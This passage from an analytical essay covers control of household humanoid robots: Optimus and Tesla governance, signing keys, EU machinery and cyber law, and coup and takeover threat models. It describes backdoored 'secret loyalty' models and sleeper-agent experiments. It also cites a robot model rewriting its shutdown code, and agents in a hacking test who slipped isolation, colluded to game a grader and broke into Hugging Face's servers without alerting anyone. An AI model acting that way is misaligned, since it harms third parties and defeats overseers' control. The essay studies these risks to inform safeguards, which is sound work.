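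The makers say they know of no serious injury, but a rough calculation shows that this is weak evidence of safety. Suppose they are right and humanoids have so far spent the equivalent of 5,000 robot-years close to people, a guess that may well be too high. After *n* robot-years without a serious injury, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per robot-year, which here is 0.06%. At that rate, a million household robots would seriously injure about 600 people a year. The real number might be far lower, but the record is too short to show that, and it includes only the injuries the makers have heard about.

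## Tesla's Optimus and the maker's control

A robot's strength is a bigger worry when someone other than its owner decides what it does. In a capture, a robot working as designed carries out a properly signed instruction from its maker, and the owner finds out later or never. Tesla is a useful case because its chief executive has talked openly about who should control its robots and because, as a public company, it has to disclose who holds the votes.

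### The "robot army" remarks

On Tesla's investor call of 22 October 2025, a shareholder asked what stood in the way of selling Optimus. Musk talked about the hand, the software and the missing supply chain. He then wondered aloud whether he might one day lose his position after building what he called an "enormous robot army". He said he wanted a strong influence over the robots, though not control, and would not feel comfortable building them without that influence.

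Accounts differ on how Musk described his concern. The Wired report quoted in The Autopian's *Tesla’s Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What’s Most Important* has "voting control", while Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* has "money and control". "Voting control" fits better with the rest of his answer, which was about losing his position.

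Musk returned to the subject at the end of the call and called ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors how to vote, "corporate terrorists". Both firms had opposed the pay award that Tesla's board was proposing for him, and many index funds follow their advice. He has said he wants about a quarter of the votes, which would still let shareholders fire him "if I go insane".

When Musk spoke of a "robot army," he took it for granted that whoever runs Tesla will have power over the robots it has built. If buyers fully commanded their own robots, he would have no control over them to lose by being ousted. The phrase may only have been a vivid way to describe a large number of machines. Optimus is not a weapon, and even Electrek's hostile commentary grants that it had shown nothing to frighten an army.

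### The award and his stake

Shareholders approved the award in November 2025, with over 75% support according to Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025) and 77% according to PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*. The award consists of about 424 million shares in twelve parts. For each part, Tesla has to reach a set market value, ranging from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and meet operational targets, which include the million Optimus deliveries.

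Musk had earned none of the twelve parts by October 2026, according to Reuters' *Tesla asks shareholders to re-elect Musk, Denholm and Straubel*. Until he earns a part, Tesla's corporate secretary votes its shares in the same proportions as all the others, so they can't change a result. Musk can't withdraw the secretary's authority to vote them, according to a share filing published by Tesla.

Musk's stake has grown anyway, from about 13% at the time of the call to 19.8%. Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated his 2018 award, which seems to account for most of the increase. He exercised the options from that award in June 2026. If he also earned the whole 2025 award, he would hold about 28%, by rough arithmetic from these figures, more than he asked for.

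How hard it would be to outvote him depends on how many other shareholders take part. Suppose that a simple majority decides, that Musk votes all his shares, and that 70% of the other shares vote. If his stake is *s*, his opponents need this fraction of the other votes:

½ × (1 + *s* ÷ (0.7 × (1 − *s*))).

Musk could still lose a shareholder vote, but only if holders of a large majority of the other shares voted against him. They would need 61% of those shares if he held 13% of the company, 68% at his present stake, and 78% if he held 28%.

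Replacing the board would also take time. Tesla has nine directors with three-year terms, and only three seats came up in 2026. At that pace, opponents would need to win at two annual meetings to replace a majority. On 3 December 2026, shareholders re-elected Musk and the two other candidates, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*. For later meetings, Tesla is introducing standing instructions that let small investors automatically vote as the board recommends. Investors can exempt mergers and contested elections, but the programme will probably still help the sitting directors.

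A merger between Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, could change the balance faster, and both companies have set up committees to examine one. Dow (2026) argues in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that it would shrink every shareholder's stake except Musk's. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told the December meeting that there was no agreement and might never be one.

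Shareholders are a weak check on capture even when they are free to oust the chief executive. They vote once a year, while a signed update can reach a whole fleet in hours. Their interests also differ from those of the people who live with the robots. Someone who buys an Optimus gets no vote at Tesla, and a shareholder might profit from an update the robot's owner would hate.

### Optimus in production

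No household fleet of Optimus robots exists yet for anyone to capture. Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started production in Fremont, California, and called the output its first production-quality robots, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Musk wants to reach 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or just over a million a year, which is the line's full planned capacity. He told investors that this would take at least a year and perhaps a little longer, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. Tesla has not published a price or the number built so far.

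At the December meeting, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. He guessed that Optimus might eventually bring in 80% of Tesla's revenue. His earlier dates for robots have slipped, so this one may too. The wait gives buyers and regulators some time to decide who will command the robots before millions are in use.

### A stop in read-only memory

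Musk offered a partial answer at Tesla's AI Day in 2022. According to the second-hand account in Not Tesla App's *Everything we know about Optimus, the Tesla Robot*, he described a "localized control ROM" with no internet connection that could turn the robot off, and he imagined it as a stop button or a remote control. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot’s AI progress* (2023) reports that in September 2023 he again promised convenient ways to switch the robot off.

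Running the robot's stop function from read-only memory (ROM) is a sound idea, because the factory sets the contents permanently and an over-the-air update can't rewrite them. The stop would work against an intruder, a disobedient model and Tesla itself.

But neither promise covers what the memory would connect to. If it only sends the main computer a halt signal, Tesla could send that computer an update that makes it ignore the signal. If it cuts the motor power directly, no update can block it, but it would have to give a walking Optimus a fixed few seconds to sit down first. To document such a stop, Tesla would have to publish the wiring, the time limit and the results of tests with the main software deliberately corrupted. An independent laboratory could then repeat the tests on a production robot.

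### Owning a robot and commanding it

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, already shows that owning a machine doesn't guarantee control over it. Tesla opened orders at $29,990 in November 2026. According to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Tesla's staff remotely move a Cybercab that gets stuck, and the software that would let owners do this isn't finished. Musk gave the unfinished software as a reason for selling only a few at first. Someone who bought a Cybercab before the software was ready would have to rely on Tesla to move it when it got stuck.

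The most important power over a household robot is control of the key that signs its software updates. If Tesla updates Optimus the way it updates its cars, the company will hold that key, and an owner may at most be able to postpone an update.

Whoever writes the refusal rules decides which orders count as legitimate. A maker might have the robot refuse to open its own casing for an independent repairer, or refuse to help a customer move to a competitor's service. Musk's idea of an Optimus that follows offenders goes further, because the robot would take its orders from a court or from Tesla, and the offender would have no authority over it.

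The robot's cameras raise a privacy problem that Tesla has had before. In 2023 former employees told Reuters that staff had shared private recordings from customers' cars among themselves, some filmed inside garages. A humanoid would also need to see inside rooms such as the bedroom to tidy them. A lens cover that the owner can slide shut would protect against both staff and intruders, though the robot could do little work with the cover closed.

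An owner can switch off the robot, but usually cannot cut off the maker's access and keep the robot working. The second-generation DJI vacuum comes close to allowing this with its local mode. This is much harder to do with a humanoid whose speech or planning runs on remote servers. On the October 2025 call, Musk said that Grok, the AI model of his company xAI, handles voice recognition and speech for Optimus. An owner's spoken order may therefore depend on xAI as well as Tesla, which sold the robot.

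### What happened to Moxie

Owners can also lose the use of a robot because its maker runs out of money. Moxie was a small talking robot for children, which the California company Embodied sold for about $800. It relied on a language model on remote servers to hold conversations. In late 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through, and that the robots families had bought would lose their main functions, including conversation, when the servers shut down.

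Embodied's staff then produced software called OpenMoxie, which lets an owner run a replacement server on a home computer. This kept some robots working, but each Moxie first needed an update from Embodied to let it connect to a different server. If the company had shut everything down overnight, owners would have had no authorised way to switch servers.

Moxie's closure stopped many robots at once, but nobody turned them against the families. A bankrupt maker's signing key may also be sold, and the buyer could use it on every robot still in service, including those whose owners chose the original company because they trusted it. A sale contract could prevent this by requiring the maker to deposit the software and keys with an independent trustee, who would release them to owners if the company closed.

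Losing a robot that lifts someone out of bed would be harder on a household than losing Moxie's conversation. If such a robot's basic movements run without a server, the household loses only new features and repairs when the maker closes.

### Soldiers who can refuse

A maker's power over robots would be far more dangerous if robots did the work of soldiers and police. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought. Their subject is advanced AI in general, with robots as one of its uses. The argument has four premises:

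1. People who seize power illegally have needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse.
2. AI systems may become able to do the work of those people.
3. Someone could make these systems loyal to one person or a small group, openly or in secret.
4. A few people may control the most capable systems while nobody else has anything comparable.

If all four hold, a small group could take over a country with very little human support.

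There is good historical evidence for the first premise. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Shared software would remove much of this protection. Suppose a plot needs 20 units to obey, and each unit independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%.

If the same AI model runs all 20 units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so at the same refusal rate the plot has an 80% chance of succeeding. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since they watch what other units do, but watching each other can also spread a refusal.

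The third premise covers two different dangers, open loyalty and secret loyalty. Open loyalty needs no new technology, because a fleet that accepts any update signed with one key already serves whoever controls that key, unless something else limits what the robots will do. Secret loyalty would be a feature that a model's builders had hidden in it, such as a phrase that makes the robots take orders from one person. The robots would behave normally in every home and every test until someone used the phrase.

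Experiments with chatbots suggest that such a feature could survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Davidson and colleagues add that an AI system with a secret loyalty might help develop its successor and pass the loyalty on, in which case very few people would ever need to know about it.

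They propose that developers and governments adopt rules requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and military systems to obey the law instead of one leader. They also want outside experts to look for secret loyalties in these systems, and strong computer security to prevent insiders from adding them. Companies should publish the rules that their models follow and share access to the strongest capabilities more widely. No small group should control enough military AI to seize power.

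One objection is that human refusal is not very dependable either. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him and the army went in anyway. A robot that reliably followed the law might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Davidson and colleagues hope for such robots, but the safeguard would then depend on whoever can change how they interpret the law.

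A second objection is that many people would have to keep quiet. Engineers, auditors and military buyers all handle such systems, and any of them might notice something or talk. This is a real obstacle today, but it shrinks as AI models take over more of the engineering, so it is least reassuring in the future the report describes.

Opponents would also have their own AI systems and robots. Rival fleets would make a takeover harder, as long as they came from different makers and no state commanded all of them. The fourth premise is therefore the least certain. The first three make a strong case against giving armed robots a single master, even if no one ever monopolizes the best systems.

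Household robots are much less useful than military ones for staging a coup, but their capture can be serious without one. A maker could, for example, use a million robots to listen for criticism of itself without any of them using physical force.

### The case for a strong maker

A maker with central control can repair a dangerous fault without waiting for owners, many of whom would never bring their machines in. DJI did this with its vacuum servers. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its driver-assistance software and sent most of them the fix over the air.

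Central control also protects people from robot owners. A man who wants a robot to lock up his father should not be able to delete the rule that stops it. The maker can disable stolen robots too. It can also use the whole fleet's records to find problems that no single household could notice, such as a staircase movement that causes falls.

Having one company control the software also makes accountability clearer, because an injured person knows whom to sue. If the owner, a repairer and an online volunteer have each changed something, each can blame the others. But this helps only if outsiders can find out what the company did. If the company holds the only records of the commands it sent, an owner can't easily prove that a robot acted on one of them.

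The maker needs to be able to act quickly for the fleet, but the owner needs protection from some of those actions. Most proposed remedies limit one part of the maker's power.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signing keys | An update that the maker's management imposes alone | Harmful commands that need no update |
| Outside audit of updates | Hidden functions in ordinary software | A well-hidden loyalty in an AI model |
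| Owner consent | Unwanted changes, if refusing has no penalty | Changes that owners accept unread; unrepaired faults |
| Local stop | Any movement, once someone presses it | Spying, and movement while nobody is near |
| Open software | Loss of the robot when its maker closes | Owners or thieves removing the refusal rules |

Sharing keys among several employees helps against theft, but much less against capture, because one chief executive can put pressure on all of them. At least one key has to be held outside the company. The robot could require each update to be signed by any two of the maker, a safety institute and an association of owners. The maker could then get an update approved even if one of the others was slow to answer, but could not approve it alone. In an emergency, robots could accept an update signed only by the maker, then go back to the old version after three days unless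 a second signature arrived.

An outside signer needs to know what it is signing. For ordinary software, an auditor can read the source code, build the program from it and check that the result matches the file the robots will install. An AI model is much harder to inspect because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. Trial and error is also unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a random ten-digit number, an auditor who tries a million numbers has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting it.

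Auditors do better when they can look inside the model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four teams examined a model with a concealed aim. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data found the aim, and the team without that access did not. The experiment covered only one model with one planted aim, so it is weak evidence of how often audits would succeed. But it suggests that an auditor is a weak check if the maker only lets them talk to the robot.

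Consent works only if owners can practically say no. If a robot stops working until its owner accepts the new terms, the owner will accept them. A maker could separate security repairs from new features and keep supplying the repairs to owners who decline the features. Maintaining several versions would cost the company money, and the support would need a fixed period, perhaps five years.

Open software gives owners the most freedom but also the most ways to make a robot dangerous. The safety controller and its force limits should therefore stay locked even if the planning software is open. Owners could then choose another company's AI model without being able to make the robot's arm hit harder.

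For homes, the best place to start is a local stop button and a rule that an outside party must sign software updates. The button protects a person in the room even if every signer is corrupt, but people who don't yet know they have a reason to press it need the protection of the signature. The rule should also cover remote commands to the whole fleet, or a maker could get around it by sending orders instead of updates. Neither safeguard helps much if all the signers answer to the same government and that government has taken control of the fleet, so at least one signing key should be held in another country.

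## European rules on stopping, securing and updating robots

Suppose that a family in Lyon buys a 60 kg humanoid in March 2028 from a company outside the European Union. The robot walks on two legs, takes spoken orders and gets its updates over Wi-Fi from the maker's servers. Three EU laws are relevant to it:

- The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, deals with physical safety. It applies from 20 January 2027, six days later than the first printed version stated.
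- The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, deals with the security of connected products. The duty to report exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.
- The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An amendment of July 2026 took machinery out of most of it and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to put matching rules into the Machinery Regulation.

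### Machine or household appliance

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. Its preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A maker could argue that a housework robot with Wi-Fi is also a household appliance. If that argument succeeded, the robot would have to meet only the general safety objectives of the radio equipment rules, not the Machinery Regulation's detailed requirements for emergency stops and software logs.

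The argument looks weak, because the EU recognised ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, under the older machinery law, which suggests that regulators regard such robots as machinery. But the text doesn't make clear whether humanoids count, and the Commission should settle this before they are common in homes. The rest of this account assumes that the Lyon robot is a machine.

### What the stop must do

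The maker must fit at least one emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the robot. It must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A maker can therefore let the robot sit down before the power goes off. A power cut that made a 60 kg robot fall on a child would probably break the rule.

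Two exceptions in the Machinery Regulation could also weaken its stopping rules for humanoids. A maker may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, and the maker of a robot that falls over when it stops might try to claim this exception. The section on stopping does not apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function", which for a humanoid presumably means walking.

Separate rules on travel require that a "driver", who may be on foot or at a remote control, be able to slow and stop the machine. Where safety requires it, the driver must also have an independent emergency device. A robot walking by itself has no driver, and it needs a fenced area, sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both. The Lyon robot's button must therefore stop its arms. It's unclear whether the law also requires the button to stop its legs, though a careful maker would have it stop both.

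Machines must also be stable enough not to fall over, but a two-legged robot isn't stable without power. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the Regulation only requires makers to come as close as possible. But makers must also remove hazards through design before adding protective devices, so an inspector could reasonably ask why a robot for a flat without stairs needs legs.

The Regulation is clearer about disobedience. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the robot from stopping. Palisade's robot dog, whose model sometimes rewrote the shutdown code, would have broken this rule if it had been a household product, regardless of why the model did so. But the Regulation does not define "stop command", so a manufacturer could dispute whether a shouted "stop" counts.

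### Software that changes after the sale

The maker's risk assessment must cover the updates the maker foresees at the time of sale and the ways the robot's behaviour is meant to develop. A robot that keeps learning must stay within its "defined task and movement space". Its control system must block any change to its settings that could create a hazard, and people must be able to correct the robot at any time. The task limit makes sense for a machine that stacks pallets, but it barely restricts a robot sold to do anything around the house.

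Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a change to a machine that its maker did not plan and that creates a danger requiring new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's duties and must assess the machine again. A repair company that installed software to make the robot's arms faster could fall under this rule. The family would not, because private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

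Updates the maker planned are not substantial modifications either. If the maker intended from the start to raise the robot's top speed from 1.2 to 4.0 m/s, its original risk assessment would have to cover the higher speed, but the update would not require a new one. The rule therefore relies heavily on the maker describing its plans honestly before the first sale.

### Break-ins, logs and security updates

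The Machinery Regulation requires a robot's control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A remote control must also affect only the machine it is meant for, so a humanoid with the flaw found in DJI's and Shark's vacuums would break the regulation. But the maker is not a third party to its own robot, so these requirements protect a family much less against the maker than against hijackers.

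The requirement to keep logs could help more. The robot has to record every intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not, so the record should include the maker's own updates. The log of interventions and safety software versions covers five years, and a learning robot must also keep data on its safety decisions for one year. However, the only purpose of these records is to show a national authority that the robot meets the requirements, if the authority requests them and gives its reasons. The family can find out which safety software is installed but has no right under these rules to read the logs. If the family suspects the maker of misusing the robot, it has to persuade an authority to investigate.

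The Cyber Resilience Act also covers servers that the maker designed and the robot needs for its functions. It requires the maker to repair security flaws without delay and to provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where technically feasible, the maker must deliver these updates separately from new features, so that an owner can have a dangerous flaw repaired without accepting a new data-collection feature. Security updates should normally install automatically, but owners of consumer products must be able to postpone them or opt out.

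When a maker learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw, it has 24 hours to send a first warning to the national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users. These deadlines are demanding for a company, but an infection that doubled every hour could reach a million robots before the first warning was due.

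Manufacturers must report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. DJI found no misuse of its server fault, so a similar case would probably not require a report. The reporting duty covers robots sold before December 2027, but the other main duties don't apply to them unless someone substantially modifies them later. Most of the humanoids that Unitree and Agibot have shipped will therefore never have to meet the full requirements.

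### Supervision from a distance

The Machinery Regulation requires self-driving mobile machines to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. A supervisor receives information and warnings from the machine and can remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may take these actions only while they can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras. The machine's control system must carry out its safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor is giving the orders.

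This works well for a tractor in a field. The Regulation does not specify whether the supervisor in the Lyon flat might be a parent with a phone or an employee of the maker who looks through the robot's cameras. A remote worker who steers the robot's arms to load the dishwasher does more than supervision allows and would have to use a remote control that meets the rules for drivers.

The machine must not be able to operate when supervision is inactive. If a maker ran supervision through its own servers, this safety rule would require it to stop every robot when those servers failed. The maker could avoid this by letting a phone in the home connect directly to the robot, or by arguing that the words "where relevant" exclude household robots.

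### What happened to Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This seemed the obvious rule to apply to a robot run by an AI model.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly. Article 14 is not one of them. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, which may be too late for the family's purchase in March.

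Supporters of the change wanted to spare makers from overlapping procedures. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a maker should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This saves makers work, and the requirements stay the same if the Commission copies them faithfully.

A bigger problem is that the new requirements may not cover the model that plans the robot's tasks. They apply only to high-risk systems, and an AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it meets both of these conditions:

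- it is a safety component, or is itself the machine;
- the law requires an outside body to assess the machine.

Under the Omnibus, a system used only for convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A planning model that might pour boiling water over a child's hand seems to fall under this exception. But the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment only for learned software that performs a safety function, such as detecting people. If the Lyon robot uses an ordinary safety controller without machine learning, the maker can assess the whole robot itself, and the planning model is probably never classified as high-risk.

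This is defensible for the emergency stop, where a simple controller is better than one that depends on AI, but less so for the many dangerous actions that a simple controller can't recognise.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

The maker must meet all these duties. Because the maker is outside the EU, an importer must check that it carried out the required assessment, and a company established in the EU must answer to the authorities.

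| Duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, secure controls, logs, supervision | The maker before sale, then national market surveillance authorities | Set by each EU country; the authorities can also order a recall |
| Safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning | An independent assessment body before sale, then the same authorities | As above |
| Security updates and repairs | Usually the maker before sale, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
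| Reports of exploited flaws | The response team and ENISA receive them; national authorities enforce the duty | As for security updates |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI, by August 2028 | The bodies that check machinery | Machinery penalties, not the AI Act's fines |

A company that sold a million robots a year at €20,000 each would have a turnover of €20 billion. Its maximum fine for failing to provide security updates would be €500 million, or €500 per robot. The penalty for an unsafe emergency stop could be much smaller, depending on the country.

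The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Suppose the Lyon robot uses a neural network to judge whether it can stop without falling, and the network never changes after it leaves the factory. The maker could argue that the network doesn't evolve and so needs no outside assessment. But Long and colleagues measured errors in such a network after its training had finished, so exempting networks that no longer change would miss a serious risk.

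Makers normally show that they meet the requirements by following a harmonised standard, which is a standard the EU has officially recognised. The standard for walking robots is not due until mid-2028 and does not cover use in homes. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until suitable standards exist, makers must assess risks using current technical standards and should consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

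Makers of humanoids can assess their own machines even if they do not follow a suitable harmonised standard. Makers of portable chainsaws for woodworking would need an outside assessment in that case, because those chainsaws are on a list of machines with this rule and humanoids are not. The Commission can add a category to the list without a new law. Its criteria include a serious potential risk combined with missing standards or uncertain methods of assessment, and humanoids fit this description well. A member state can oblige the Commission to assess a category by raising concerns about it.

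After a robot is sold, a national authority can demand the robot's technical documents, including source code if needed to check safety. The authority can also order repairs or a recall, even for a robot that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous.

### What no rule covers

None of the three laws directly addresses the failure of a whole fleet. Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot that loses its connection must not create a hazard. A care robot that sits down safely when the maker's servers fail meets this requirement, even if 100,000 others sit down at the same moment. The Regulation has rules for machines that work together as a unit, but robots in separate homes don't share a task. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to protect essential functions against attack, but not to release updates in stages or limit how many robots can receive a faulty update at once.

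The laws also do not specify who may disable a robot remotely. Robots must reject unauthorised commands, but the maker largely decides who is authorised. If the Lyon family missed a subscription payment and the maker switched the robot off, they might have a claim under contract law, but only after the robot had stopped. A government that found a fleet dangerous could order the maker to correct the fault, and the maker might respond by disabling the robots. No rule determines whether the maker must first check that no robot is carrying someone downstairs.

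European law does not give owners a right to an emergency stop that the maker cannot alter. A maker that removed the stop through an update would break the law, and an authority could punish it, but the law does not require a design that makes such an update impossible. Makers must protect safety software from "accidental or intentional corruption", but a maker's own signed update would normally be treated as legitimate. A harmonised standard for household humanoids could close this gap by requiring a stop whose circuit and timing no update can change. Legislation would be stronger, because makers can choose not to follow a standard if they meet the legal requirements in another way.

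### The United States and China

American law relies more on action after a product has caused harm or proved defective. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of household products, and companies must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Injured people can sue under state product liability law. The EU also has liability rules, and its new directive explicitly covers software and updates for products sold after 9 December 2026.

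Proposals in Congress on humanoids have focused on where the robots come from. The American Security Robotics Act, as introduced in 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other countries classed as adversaries. This could reduce the risk of a foreign state taking control of robots in government buildings. It would not stop a family from buying the same robots, or protect owners of American robots from the manufacturer.

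China's industry ministry published guidelines for humanoids in 2023, mainly to develop the industry and its supply chain. Industry groups in Shanghai published voluntary governance guidelines in 2024, and in early 2026 a national committee released a framework for humanoid standards that includes safety and ethics. The framework sets out which standards to write but does not itself set requirements for a robot's stop button. Chinese authorities can act quickly without a detailed standard, as they did when they froze robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage.

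## A robot for every person: could the robots together overpower their owners?

If every person had a robot, billions of people could own robots that a handful of companies can also direct, because a household robot's maker can send it software and commands. Tractors with no internet connection would be different. If a government gave one to every farmer, each farmer would control one tractor, and power would be spread about as evenly as the tractors.

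The fear that the robots could together overpower their owners rests on five premises:

1. Most of the robots would run the AI models and updates of a few makers.
2. One instruction, or one shared flaw, could reach most of them.
3. They would follow that instruction against their owners' orders.
4. Owners could not stop them by hand.
5. The robots could keep going without people to run power stations, repair shops and chip factories.

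A mass stoppage requires only the first two conditions. A maker or a state that captured the robots would need the first four, but its own staff could keep the power on. All five are necessary only for AI systems to take over without human allies.

### A few makers and fewer models

Agibot and Unitree shipped about three-quarters of the humanoids in the first half of 2026, but shares of such a small market are a poor guide to shares of a market of a billion robots. The car industry still has more than a dozen large companies after more than a century.

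Fewer companies will probably supply the software than the hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reports that foundation models have become the default way to make robots handle objects. A company trains such a model on a very large dataset and then adapts it to particular tasks. The initial training is expensive, so a company that makes robot hardware may prefer to license a model. Similarly, many brands sell phones, but nearly all phones run Android or iOS.

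A common measure of concentration converts unequal makers into an equivalent number of equal ones:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of the makers' shares).

Suppose two makers have 37.5% of the robots each and five others have 5% each. This market is as concentrated as one with 3.4 equal makers. If one of the large makers used its own planning model and the other six makers all licensed another, the effective number of models would be 1.9.

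Politics makes a single worldwide fleet less likely. A bill in Congress would keep Chinese humanoids out of American federal agencies, and other governments may also prefer robots from makers they can supervise. But separate Chinese and American fleets would not protect a family whose whole country used the same one, so the first premise is more plausible for one country than for the world.

### How far one instruction would reach

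A single fault can affect a large share of one maker's connected machines, as with the Shark vacuums. An intruder needs a separate way into each maker's fleet, unless the makers share a supplier.

The size of the message affects how much time people have to detect a capture. Sending 10 gigabytes of new software to each of a billion robots means delivering 10 exabytes, which would probably take days and give people time to examine the first copies. A 100-byte trigger for a function already on the robots adds up to only 100 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Someone planning a capture would do better to install the function months ahead and leave it dormant, because a staged release would then reveal nothing.

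The threat also depends on what the robots have to do. They can obey an order to stop in any home, but to keep families indoors they would have to handle a billion different doors and floor plans. Epoch AI warns that most demonstrations show robots tuned to specific tasks in specific settings, and that nobody should assume a skill transfers unless a test shows it does. Most of today's robots would fail to keep a family indoors. But a robot that can tidy any kitchen has much of the general skill required, so this protection will weaken as robots improve.

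### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Whether the robots would follow a hostile instruction depends on how it reaches them. If an update replaces the motion software, the new software may have no ability to refuse. An instruction in words goes to the planning model, which may refuse, although the models in the RoboHarm tests seldom did. Copies of a model could also begin to act together without an instruction from any person, as software agents did in July 2026.

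Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the event during six days at OpenAI, which had been running the agents (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills. Each agent was a copy of an AI model, working alone on a long task. It had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness, but roughly 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

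About 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this traffic was about ways to cheat the program that would grade them. On 11 July they began to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

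Most of the agents apparently joined the attack without being ordered to. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were looking for information about the grader or access to it, while only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the others could learn from the result. The researchers describe one agent that declined to take part. They found no agent that alerted a person, and only three to six that considered doing so.

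The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than these accounts of motives. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, read most of them.

For a robot fleet, the most worrying finding is that the copies behaved so similarly. People in a conspiracy may refuse to take part or tell outsiders, but very few of the hundreds of agents in this situation did either. The agents got around their isolation through one shared service, and household robots would share several, such as update servers and software stores. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but new agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July.

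Still, the incident doesn't show that household robots would turn on their owners. The agents were taking a hacking test, and at least GPT-5.6 Sol was running without its usual filters against hacking. They were apparently trying to pass the test, not to hurt anyone. Wijk and colleagues don't describe the agents ignoring any order to stop, so it is not evidence of shutdown resistance.

Physical action is also much harder to repeat. Hundreds of agents can try variations of a command, and most failures have few consequences for them. A robot that tries to hold a door shut may get only one attempt, in front of a witness who can push back or call for help.

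The attack subsided on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons the researchers could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The agents had cooperated with each other, but they still depended on computers that people could switch off.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who discusses his work at the AI company Anthropic in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, has argued that this dependence would not save people from more capable systems. He sets aside why AI systems would attack and asks whether they would win if they all tried.

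His argument does not require machines that are cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do any job a person could do remotely at a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for the training could then run the system for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years,

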